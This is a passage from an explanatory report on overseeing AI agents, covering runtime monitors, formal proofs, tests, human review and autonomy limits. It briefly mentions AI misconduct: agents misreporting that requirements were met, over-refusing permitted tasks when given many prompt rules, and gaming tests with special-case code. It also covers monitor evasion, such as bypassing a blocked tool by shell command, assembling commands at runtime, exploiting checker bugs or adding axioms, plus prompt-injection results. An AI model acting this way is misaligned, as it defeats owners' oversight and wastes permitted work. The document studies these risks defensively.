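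### AgentSpec: a trigger, a check and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for rules that a monitor can apply. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and the response if they all hold. The shop's rule about customer records could look like this:

```
rule @protect_customers
trigger DatabaseCommand
check writes_customer_table
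enforce stop
end
```

Instead of stopping the run, the system could ask the user, carry out a prepared action, or return the problem to the language model so that it can choose another step. A programmer still has to write the code behind `writes_customer_table`, and mistakes in that code would make the rule unreliable.

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories, the 58 programs didn't contain the requested flaw. Excluding those, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let about a sixth run because they judged them harmless. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the rules would catch risks that nobody had described beforehand.

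In tests on agents that control a robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task, such as pouring water onto a laptop, but the share of safe tasks that the agent completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the conditions added little delay. It took 1.1 milliseconds for robots and 2.8 for code, while whole runs took about 10 and 25 seconds.

Writing the rules takes more effort than running them, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write some. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code in cases it had not seen. Some of the rules were too narrow and protected only the sensitive files named in the examples. Others were too broad, including one that banned all pouring, even watering a houseplant.

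### VIGIL: checking the whole history

Some violations consist of a missing step, so no single call looks wrong. Li and colleagues describe an agent that processed dashcam video to find moving objects. It estimated the camera's own motion and used that estimate to produce the final result, but skipped a check that the rules required before the estimate was used. Every call was permissible by itself, and the final file passed its format test.

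VIGIL catches such cases with rules that tie two events to the same object. For the shop, such a rule could refer to versions of the site:

$$\text{publish}(e, x) \;\rightarrow\; \bigvee_{e' \prec e} \text{pass}(e', x).$$

If event $e$ publishes version $x$, then some earlier event $e'$ must be a passed test of that version. Suppose the tests at action 40 covered version 7, an edit at action 52 created version 8, and the agent tries to publish version 8 at action 53. VIGIL gives the facts of the run and the formula to a logic solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together. These conditions can't, because no event tested version 8. The solver also returns a smallest set of conditions that produces the contradiction, which identifies the publication at action 53 as the call to block.

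A language model drafts the formulas from written instructions, but only the solver decides the verdict. If an agent wrongly concludes that it ran the right test, that conclusion doesn't affect the result.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which they had labelled as violations. They compared it with AgentSpec, Progent (which gives each tool a list of permitted uses) and a language model that read the whole run.

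| System | Violations caught, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL caught 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. The comparison favors VIGIL, because many of the violations depended on the order of events or on which file a step had used. On two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation, its F1 score was at most 0.3 points above the best rival's. Li and colleagues also excluded runs whose logs lacked the evidence to judge them, so the 95.8% applies only to violations that the log shows.

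The share of correct alarms also depends on how common violations are. Nearly half of the test runs contained a violation. If only one run in a hundred did, and VIGIL kept the same error rates, about 91% of its alarms would be false. An owner who had to investigate every alarm might soon switch VIGIL off.

In a more realistic test, VIGIL monitored 216 runs in which agents used published *skills* (packages of instructions and scripts) from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. It raised 44 alarms, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them. In one case, a Databricks skill told the agent to stop if a command-line program was missing or out of date. The agent checked the version but continued without getting the answer it needed.

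Other violations came from gaps in the instructions. One NVIDIA skill set no limit on retries, so an agent kept submitting jobs to expensive processors after earlier jobs had failed. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. A monitor can also help people find mistakes in their rules.

The researchers replaced outside tools with stand-ins in these runs, so they learned which calls VIGIL would have blocked but not whether the agents could have finished their tasks afterwards. VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds per run. The language model spent 4.05 seconds of that translating the rules, which a company could avoid by saving the translations for reuse. The logical check took 0.27 seconds. At that speed, checking each of the 59 actions in a typical coding session would add about 16 seconds.

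### ContrAgent: blocking during live tasks

Xiao and colleagues provide the best evidence on how blocking affects an agent's work. They ran a customer-service agent on tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. Company rules permitted some tasks and forbade others. A good safeguard should let the agent complete the permitted tasks and stop it from completing the forbidden ones.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped | Extra time per task (median) |
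|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Putting the rules in the prompt made the agent refuse many tasks that the rules allowed. It completed 87% of permitted tasks when given one or two rules, but only 18% when given ten or more. ContrAgent doesn't require the agent to read the rules until it breaks one.

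How well prompting worked also depended heavily on the model. With a weaker model, prompting stopped 45% of forbidden tasks, down from 94%, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. But the weaker agent completed only 68% of the permitted tasks under ContrAgent, because a monitor doesn't make an agent more capable. In healthcare, even the stronger agent's completion rate fell from 90% to 83%, because it sometimes gave up after a block even though it had received the explanation and could retry.

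ContrAgent did less well on recorded runs from 23 models, catching only about 75% of the unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute almost all of the misses to requirements that their contracts didn't cover. For 19 of the models, ContrAgent raised false alarms on under 1% of safe runs. The three researchers built it from software by Sponsio Labs, where two of them work, so an independent test would be valuable.

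### Promising compliance with a stated probability

These monitors return a definite verdict on each event, whereas Bhardwaj's framework, Agent Behavioral Contracts, gives the probability that an agent will comply. According to *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a contract contains conditions for starting, hard and soft rules that apply throughout the run, and procedures for recovering from a lapse. The argument for using probabilities is that a language model's behaviour is partly random and its instructions are in ordinary language, so the usual methods of proving software correct don't apply.

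Even if an agent complies in 99% of runs, a shop that runs it once a day should expect three or four violations a year. That may be fine for a rule about polite wording, which no program can check exactly, but it would be a poor guarantee for the customer table, where a monitor could block the write.

The promise is weaker for a team of agents. If ten agents each comply with probability 0.95, the chance that all ten comply is about 60% if their failures are independent, and could be anywhere from 50% to 95% if they are not. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* addresses this problem without assuming independence, which is sensible because agents built on the same model probably make many of the same mistakes.

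### Actions the monitor misses or misreads

Schneider's theory assumes that the monitor receives every relevant action and that the watched program can't tamper with the monitor. Both assumptions can fail for an agent with a command line. The shop's monitor might block the publishing tool, but the agent could still copy the new files straight to the web server with an ordinary command. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages has to cover every way of sending one, and that there may be many, some buried deep in a system. An inventive agent that is blocked has a reason to look for another route.

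A sandbox that removes the other routes helps with this, as does a design like Rhodes and Kang's, in which only one component holds the passwords needed to make changes. Both help more than adding rules for every command anyone can think of, which can't solve the problem.

The text of a command may also reveal little about its effects. One of VIGIL's three misses involved a script called `secure_archive.py`. The rules required the agent to check the archive before deleting the original file. The script created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original, but the monitor recorded only that the agent had run a script.

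A monitor can read a script before allowing it to run, as VIGIL does with some scripts to find their arguments. But no program can work out everything an arbitrary script will do. Some of AgentSpec's conditions search the code for particular commands, such as one that deletes files, and a script could evade that search by assembling the command while it runs. A read-only database password is much safer for the customer table than a search for suspicious text.

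Monitors also rely on labels that describe what tools do. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, which combines the agent's permissions, the owner's rules, and a description from the website or service of how risky each action is and whether it can be reversed. AgentBound applies the strictest verdict, so nothing can override a refusal.

This protects the owner only if the labels are right. Suppose the shop's software labels "refresh catalogue" as low-risk and reversible, but it overwrites every price. If the owner's rules allow reversible actions, it will pass all three checks. The owner could treat any unfamiliar tool as irreversible until they have tried it on a copy of the shop.

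### Rules that work alone but fail together

It is safe to combine monitors that can only halt a run. Schneider shows that together they enforce all of their rules, because stopping a run early never breaks a safety property. At worst, they block too much. For example, if one rule requires a report before publication and another forbids messages until the site is live, the agent can neither send the report nor publish the site.

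Monitors that alter actions can cause worse problems. Suppose the test monitor approves version 8 of the product page, and a privacy monitor then removes a customer's name, creating version 9. The shop publishes version 9 untested, even though both monitors worked correctly.

Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, studied simulated purchase orders checked by three programs. One checked whether the agent had permission to place the order, another whether the order fitted the budget, and the third whether the data behind it was valid. The third could also replace a bad price with a trusted one. In one case, an order was worth 31.06 at the wrong price, so the permission check approved it as under the agent's limit of 35.54. The corrected price raised the order to 40.02, which was over the limit, but the permission check had already finished.

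In one simulation, 239 of 10,164 orders went over a limit in this way. Besanson set the limits between the wrong and corrected values to produce the problem, so this rate isn't an estimate of how often it happens in real companies.

The sequence of changes also matters. Besanson let the budget program shrink orders that were over budget, and compared doing this before the price was corrected with doing it after. The results differed in 86 of 243 cases. If the program shrinks an order to fit the budget at the wrong price, correcting the price later can push the order over budget again.

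Besanson's remedy is to make all the changes first and then have every program check the final action. With this method, no order broke a rule in any of 30 simulations. It works if the programs eventually stop altering the action and nothing relevant, such as the remaining budget, changes between the last check and the purchase. With three or more programs that alter actions, each change could trigger another, and Besanson doesn't prove that the process would always end. The simulations involved no language model, so they show how the programs interact but not how an agent would react to them.

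### Exact about events, silent about meaning

Even a complete and correctly combined set of monitors guarantees only that certain events did or did not happen. For example, a monitor would correctly allow the agent to publish the stored product pages with their old prices, because they are the same version that passed the tests.

Kaul and colleagues write this gap as

$$R(a) = \text{Valid} \;\land\; a \notin I,$$

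where $R$ checks whether the agent has permission for action $a$, and $I$ is the set of actions that the owner actually wants. Adding rules brings the permitted actions closer to $I$, but nobody can write out $I$ in full.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or a web page, hoping that an agent will read and follow them. ContrAgent blocks actions such as sending money to an account number that appeared only in the untrusted text. When the researchers replayed recorded attacks on GPT-4o, blocking such actions reduced the share that succeeded from 47.7% to 11.1%. The agent would have completed only one fewer ordinary task.

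Across 22 models, the agent made no harmful tool call in 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed. Some of these attacks distracted it from its task, and others put the attacker's message into its reply to the user. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call using only values that were individually legitimate, so the rule had nothing to detect.

A language model can judge the content of a message or a page, which is why some companies use AI classifiers to approve actions. But the model that judged whole runs in the VIGIL study missed a third of the violations, so replacing exact rules with such a judge would lose protection. The owner can use rules and a model where each works best. A monitor that enforces exact rules can protect the customer table very well, because writing to the table is itself the harm. It can do much less for the product page, where the harm depends on what customers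 read.

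## Checking the finished work: proofs, tests and human review

Another approach is to check only what the agent delivers, not how it worked. This leaves more room for invention than rules about steps do, because the agent can use any method it finds. It works well if checking the result is much easier than producing it and if the check covers everything the owner wants. It also depends on the work having no harmful side effects. An agent could email the customer table to a stranger while building a product page, and the page could still pass every check, so the owner still needs a sandbox or a monitor to prevent that.

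### Programs that arrive with a proof

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the computer scientist George Necula described how a computer can safely run a program from a sender whom its owner has no reason to trust:

1. The owner publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory the program may read.
2. The sender runs a tool that goes through the program instruction by instruction and produces a logical formula. If the formula is true, every possible run of the program obeys the policy.
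3. The sender proves the formula and delivers the proof with the program.
4. The owner's computer generates the formula again from the program it received, and a small checker confirms that the proof establishes that formula.

Suppose the program is a packet filter, which reads pieces of data arriving over a network and decides which to keep. Every packet has a length $n$ of at least 64 bytes, and the policy forbids reading past the end of a packet. If the filter reads byte 23, counting from zero, the formula includes

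$$n \ge 64 \;\rightarrow\; 23 < n,$$

which is easy to prove. If an attacker changes the program in transit so that it reads byte 900, the owner's computer generates $n \ge 64 \rightarrow 900 < n$ instead. That is false for short packets, so no valid proof exists and the computer refuses to run the program.

Checking a proof is routine, even if finding it took great ingenuity, because every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The owner doesn't need to know who wrote the program or how, and has to trust only the policy, the tool that generates the formula, and the checker. But the proof covers only what the policy requires. For example, a filter that throws away every packet would satisfy a policy that forbids reading past the end of a packet.

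### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians now use the same division of labour on a huge scale. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each step. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof has 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code that humans have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. Nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day, but they didn't need to because the kernel checks them.

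The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) raises four questions about a formal proof: whether the formal statement says what mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not some other one, and whether the proof is valid. People have to answer the first question, but computers can do nearly all the work on the other three.

The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it well before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. In ordinary notation it reads

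$$\forall s \in \mathbb{C}:\;\; \zeta(s) = 0 \;\land\; s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \ldots\} \;\land\; s \ne 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines the formal statement clause by clause. The zeta function $\zeta$ is zero at every negative even number, so without the second condition the statement would be false, with $s = -2$ as a counterexample. The condition $s \ne 1$ excludes a point where the zeta function has no value. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one there, about −0.977. Loeffler's first version of the statement lacked this condition, and two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. The omission would have made the statement trivially false if the assigned value had been zero. It did no harm in this case, but it shows that experts can overlook such details.

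A reader also has to trust the definitions behind the symbols. Here, specialists had already vetted Mathlib's definition of $\zeta$. The definitions are harder to trust in another recent result, the company Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem about symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them in an AI-written library. Xena reports that, for some of the most intricate definitions, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

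According to the same post, the strongest evidence for that statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence against errors that make the statement false, as a missing condition can, because no valid proof would exist and someone would notice. But if an error makes the statement too easy, the computer will still accept the proof.

Answering the second and third questions mostly required computing power and caution. AI-written code could in theory delete files while compiling, so Xena describes using a sandbox to check an earlier proof of 13 million lines, and then running out of memory. For the Riemann proof, Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Without the axiom check, an agent could add an axiom that assumes what it was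 supposed to prove. Other volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.

### Who checks the checker?

The fourth question depends on the kernel, which had recently failed. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance. The proof was wrong, but both the kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs and that the proof exploited both. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the kernel bug, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have caught the error.

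Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) is more sceptical about running several checkers. Its author knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. This is a fair criticism of relying only on the number of checkers, because programmers working on the same difficult feature may make similar mistakes.

Lean's developers responded by proving a checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that everything it accepts is consistent, provided that standard set theory is. A compiler bug could still make the running program differ from the verified one, so the developers translated con-leche into a second programming language, with another proof that the translation follows the same method. Some dependence on the official kernel remains, because it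 checked con-leche's own proof. But an error in the Riemann proof would now have to get past several programs in different languages, two of which have their own proofs.

The checking was quick. According to Sutherland, con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people had worried AI agents might exploit a kernel bug to avoid the effort of a real proof. Breitner, who led the work on con-leche, had not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

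None of this explains why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge released no ordinary paper with the proof, which would run to about 60,000 pages according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Even when an AI company publishes a readable version, the computer may not have checked that version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof of a result about fluid flow with its Lean proof and found that the two arguments did not correspond. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem, but a mathematician who learns the method from the written version may be relying on steps that no one has verified.

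### Software with machine-checked proofs

An agent can deliver ordinary software in the same way, with a proof that the code meets a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program should do. For example, Claude wrote both the Con-leche checker and its proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. A proof doesn't have to make software slow. Con-leche runs faster than the official kernel, executing about 31% fewer instructions on all of Mathlib.

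AI systems have become much better at writing proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 person-years and has about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, has 13 million lines and took 11 days. For software, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) tested whether models could write code and prove that it met given specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language designed for this purpose, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. Given the progress since then, these results probably understate what current models can do.

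Those tests supplied the specification, which is often the hardest part to get right. A specification for a sorting program might require the output list $y$ to be in order:

$$\forall i < j:\;\; y_i \le y_j.$$

A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The specification must also require $y$ to contain exactly the items in the original list. This omission is easy to spot, but a similar one in the specification for a payment system may not be.

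In *VERINA* (2025), Ye and colleagues tested whether models could write specifications in addition to code and proofs. On 189 programming tasks, the best model's specifications avoided being too weak or too strict only about half the time. Newer models may do better, but recent mathematics papers show that the problem remains. OpenAI published 722 papers in October 2026, with Lean code for about 290 of the theorems. Xena reports that in around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed Lean's checks could easily have assumed so.

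The shop's owner could use the earlier price rule, that every displayed price must match the database to within a minute, as a specification. Proving that the site meets it would require a formal description of the database, the stored pages, the web server and the clock, and the proof would hold only if these behaved as described. A proof can rule out every violation of a stated requirement, including ones nobody would have tested for, but it can't cover a requirement that nobody stated. Proofs are therefore most useful for software with a short and stable specification, such as a proof checker or an encryption program.

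### Tests as partial specifications

Most software has tests instead. Each test gives the program an input and checks its response, so a set of tests specifies what the program should do in a limited number of cases. Let $C$ be the set of programs the owner would be happy with and $T$ the set of programs that pass. The tests can be wrong in two ways:

- Programs in $T$ but not in $C$ pass although the owner wouldn't want them, such as a site that shows old prices.
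- Programs in $C$ but not in $T$ fail although they would serve the owner well, such as a site that uses a different internal name from the one the test expects.

Adding tests usually lets fewer faulty solutions through, but it may also cause more correct ones to be rejected. This is a particular problem for inventive agents, because a test written with one solution in mind may reject a better one.

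SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading test of coding agents, had both problems. It contains 500 real software issues, which professional developers screened in 2024, and an agent passes if its repair satisfies the project's tests. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. An agent that has memorized the published repair can pass without being able to solve a new problem.

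OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that one of its models had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details that the agent had no reason to choose. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. OpenAI had picked tasks that looked difficult, so the proportion of flawed tasks in the full benchmark of 500 is probably lower, but the 82 found in the audit put it at 16% or more.

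FrontierCode 2.0, a more recent and broader benchmark that the company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades whether a project's maintainer would merge an agent's change, meaning accept it into the project. Maintainers usually care whether code works, but also whether other people can understand it and whether it changes anything unnecessarily. In Anthropic's November comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%. By this measure, even a leading agent's work often isn't ready for use. However, the benchmark has to predict maintainers' judgements correctly, and these are harder to determine than a test result.

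The shop's owner can keep some tests where the agent can't read or edit them. This makes it harder for the agent to write code that works only for the known cases, as the agent in *AgentSWE* did with its 2,073-line script. The owner can also ask a developer whether they would be willing to maintain the finished code.

### How well people find hidden defects

Human review is supposed to catch what the tests miss. It depends on the reviewer knowing what could go wrong, having time to look, and understanding the evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the supplied tests, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a *silent defect*, which broke a requirement but passed the tests.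 The researchers had warned all participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants readily identified the faults that the tests had exposed. But they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The researchers traced where the others got through:

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond running the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
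| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without following this route. Nearly everyone did some checking, but many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence like this but didn't realise what it meant.

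In 79% of the cases where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An owner therefore can't rely on a reviewer's confidence to decide which work needs a second review.

Participants with more programming experience fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups each had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that slower review finds more defects.

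Participants improved from 28% to 51% after seeing how their first three solutions had scored. They checked no more often than before, but were better at recognising defects. A visible failure may also have made people briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive because the second group had only six people.

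The detection rate also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so 39% is not a general rate for code review. The tasks were artificial and had low stakes, which may have made people less careful. On the other hand, two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect of some kind. Someone whose agent is usually right would have less reason to be suspicious, and might miss more.

### Better displays, more confidence

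One possible remedy is to show reviewers more of the agent's work in a clearer form. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows each step with text and screenshots.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The screen showed every step, but there was too much to read.

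The second study compared three summaries of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a list of reasonable steps may not show that one was carried out incorrectly.

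In the third study, the researchers compared the original display with a checklist that linked into the full history. Participants made 48 judgements with each.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

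The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't consider meaningful. Confidence rose most when people were wrong. With only 12 participants, the size of that effect is very uncertain, but the design may explain it. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick, which made the unsupported claim more convincing.

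A checklist would probably help more if its ticks came from an independent check. Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions, which drew their attention to choices they might otherwise have missed. In the shop example, the owner would learn more from the line "Assumes that prices may be up to an hour old" than from a diagram of 59 actions.

### What developers do in practice

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and put more effort into preparing instructions, agreeing on a plan and reviewing the finished code.

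Reviewing was hard because they hadn't written the code. One developer compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. Each time they asked the agent to fix something, they also had to review the work again, since the agent might have changed other parts. The developers had come to rely on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
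- They skimmed code and summaries for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well.

Other studies give reasons to doubt each shortcut. In the sessions Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, agents abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps. The silent defects described in *Looks Fine to Me* all passed the tests. Some of Magentic-UI's users were misled when they skimmed a process that looked reasonable. Reviewers who trust the agent in unfamiliar areas do the least checking where they would have the most trouble noticing a mistake.

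But Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that these are necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. The developers also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. This is a crude form of calibrated reliance, and it makes sense if the prototype is never put into real use.

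One participant went further and suggested that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. Mathematicians did something similar with the Riemann proof when they read the statement and left the rest to a computer. But Lean's kernel checks every step needed to establish the statement, while tests check only the cases someone chose. The suggestion is reasonable only for software in which an untested case could do little damage.

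### More work than people can review

Agents also produce work faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, but the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is encouraging, since hurried work might have led to more mistakes.

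However, reversals reveal only the problems that someone notices and considers serious enough to justify undoing the change. A defect that nobody notices could remain in the code for years. Even if the share of changes that need reversing stays at 2%, a team that goes from 1,000 changes to 2,000 goes from 20 reversals to 40. Unless reviewers get more time or help, each change also gets half as much of their attention.

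Companies can use that attention better by telling reviewers what the automatic checks have not verified. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools should explain what a passing test establishes and point out requirements that no test covers. In the study's billing task, a note that no test included a refund would have directed people to the defect. Someone still has to write that note, and if the agent does, the note may omit a requirement that the agent misunderstood.

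### When nothing can check the answer

Most artistic work and many judgements about research can't be checked with a proof or test. A computer can rerun an experiment's code and recompute its statistics, but it can't check in the same way whether the experiment was worth doing. Companies that want agents to do research therefore need to know whether AI models can judge ideas, not just produce them.

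In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. In August, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so even the best model's result is only weak evidence of skill.

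Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, though the sample is too small to show that models are getting worse at this. By contrast, an AI system helped to settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics that same month, where a computer could check every step.

These judgements are difficult even for people, who disagreed with the labels almost a quarter of the time. Asking several experts would help if they made different mistakes. If each matched the label 77% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority view of three would match it about 87% of the time. But experts who share training and assumptions will often make the same mistakes, and three reviews take three times as much expert time.

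## Limits set before the work starts

An owner can let an agent choose its own methods and still decide in advance what it can reach, spend and change. Unlike a monitor, a limit such as a read-only password works even if nobody recognises an action as harmful, because the agent can't carry it out. The owner has to assume that the limit covers every route to whatever it protects, the agent can't change the limit, and the agent can still finish the job.

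### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without involving its user. It treats autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability and from its agency, which depends partly on its tools. For example, an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency but a lot of autonomy.

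Their five levels describe what is left for the user to do:

| Level | User's role | How the user takes part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, calling on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but can't take over |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off important actions and helps when the agent is stuck |
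| 5 | Observer | Can read the log and switch the agent off |

At level 3, the shop's agent would show the owner its plan and revise it if the owner objected. Before storing finished product pages, it might ask how out of date the prices on them can be. If the owner answered "a minute", the agent would not build a version that refreshes the pages only once an hour.

At level 4, the owner would see the plan, but the agent would start without waiting for comments. It would interrupt only if it needed something, such as a missing password or permission to publish. By the time it asked to publish, the stored pages would be finished and the tests would have passed, so the owner would have to spot the price problem while reviewing that request. Level 4 takes less of the owner's time but delays the important decision. The problem could be missed at level 3 too, because the agent has to realise that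 it should ask about the age of a price. Feng and colleagues list the timing of such questions as an open problem.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes *autonomy certificates*. A government institute, nonprofit or company would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit evidence that the agent stays at or below that level, and the certifier would run its own tests. Giving the agent a new tool that can change a database could invalidate the certificate.

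To measure the level, a tester would have the agent attempt tasks alone before giving it more and more help until its success rate reached a set threshold. But an agent may need help because its developer designed it to ask or because it is bad at the task. The test therefore partly measures capability, which the framework is supposed to keep separate. A lower level doesn't always mean less risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

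### What each limit prevents and what it costs

*Least privilege* means giving an agent only the access its job requires. The shop's agent has to edit pages and read product data, so the owner can withhold access to email and give it a database login without permission to change the customer table. The agent can't delete duplicate customer records through a tool, a command or a script. The drawback is that the owner has to predict what the job requires. If the best repair is a new database index, which speeds up searches, an agent with read-only access can only recommend it.

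Permission rules don't always reduce boundary violations much. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared ways of reducing them in two coding agents, smolagents and OpenHands, running on an open Qwen model. On code-generation tasks, adding permission rules changed the average violation rate from 6.9% to 7.4% for smolagents and from 13.1% to 13.0% for OpenHands. Adding the researchers' own tools reduced the averages to 5.7% and 7.2%. Even with those tools, both agents had a file-reading violation rate of about 24%. Keeping a sensitive file off the agent's machine is safer.

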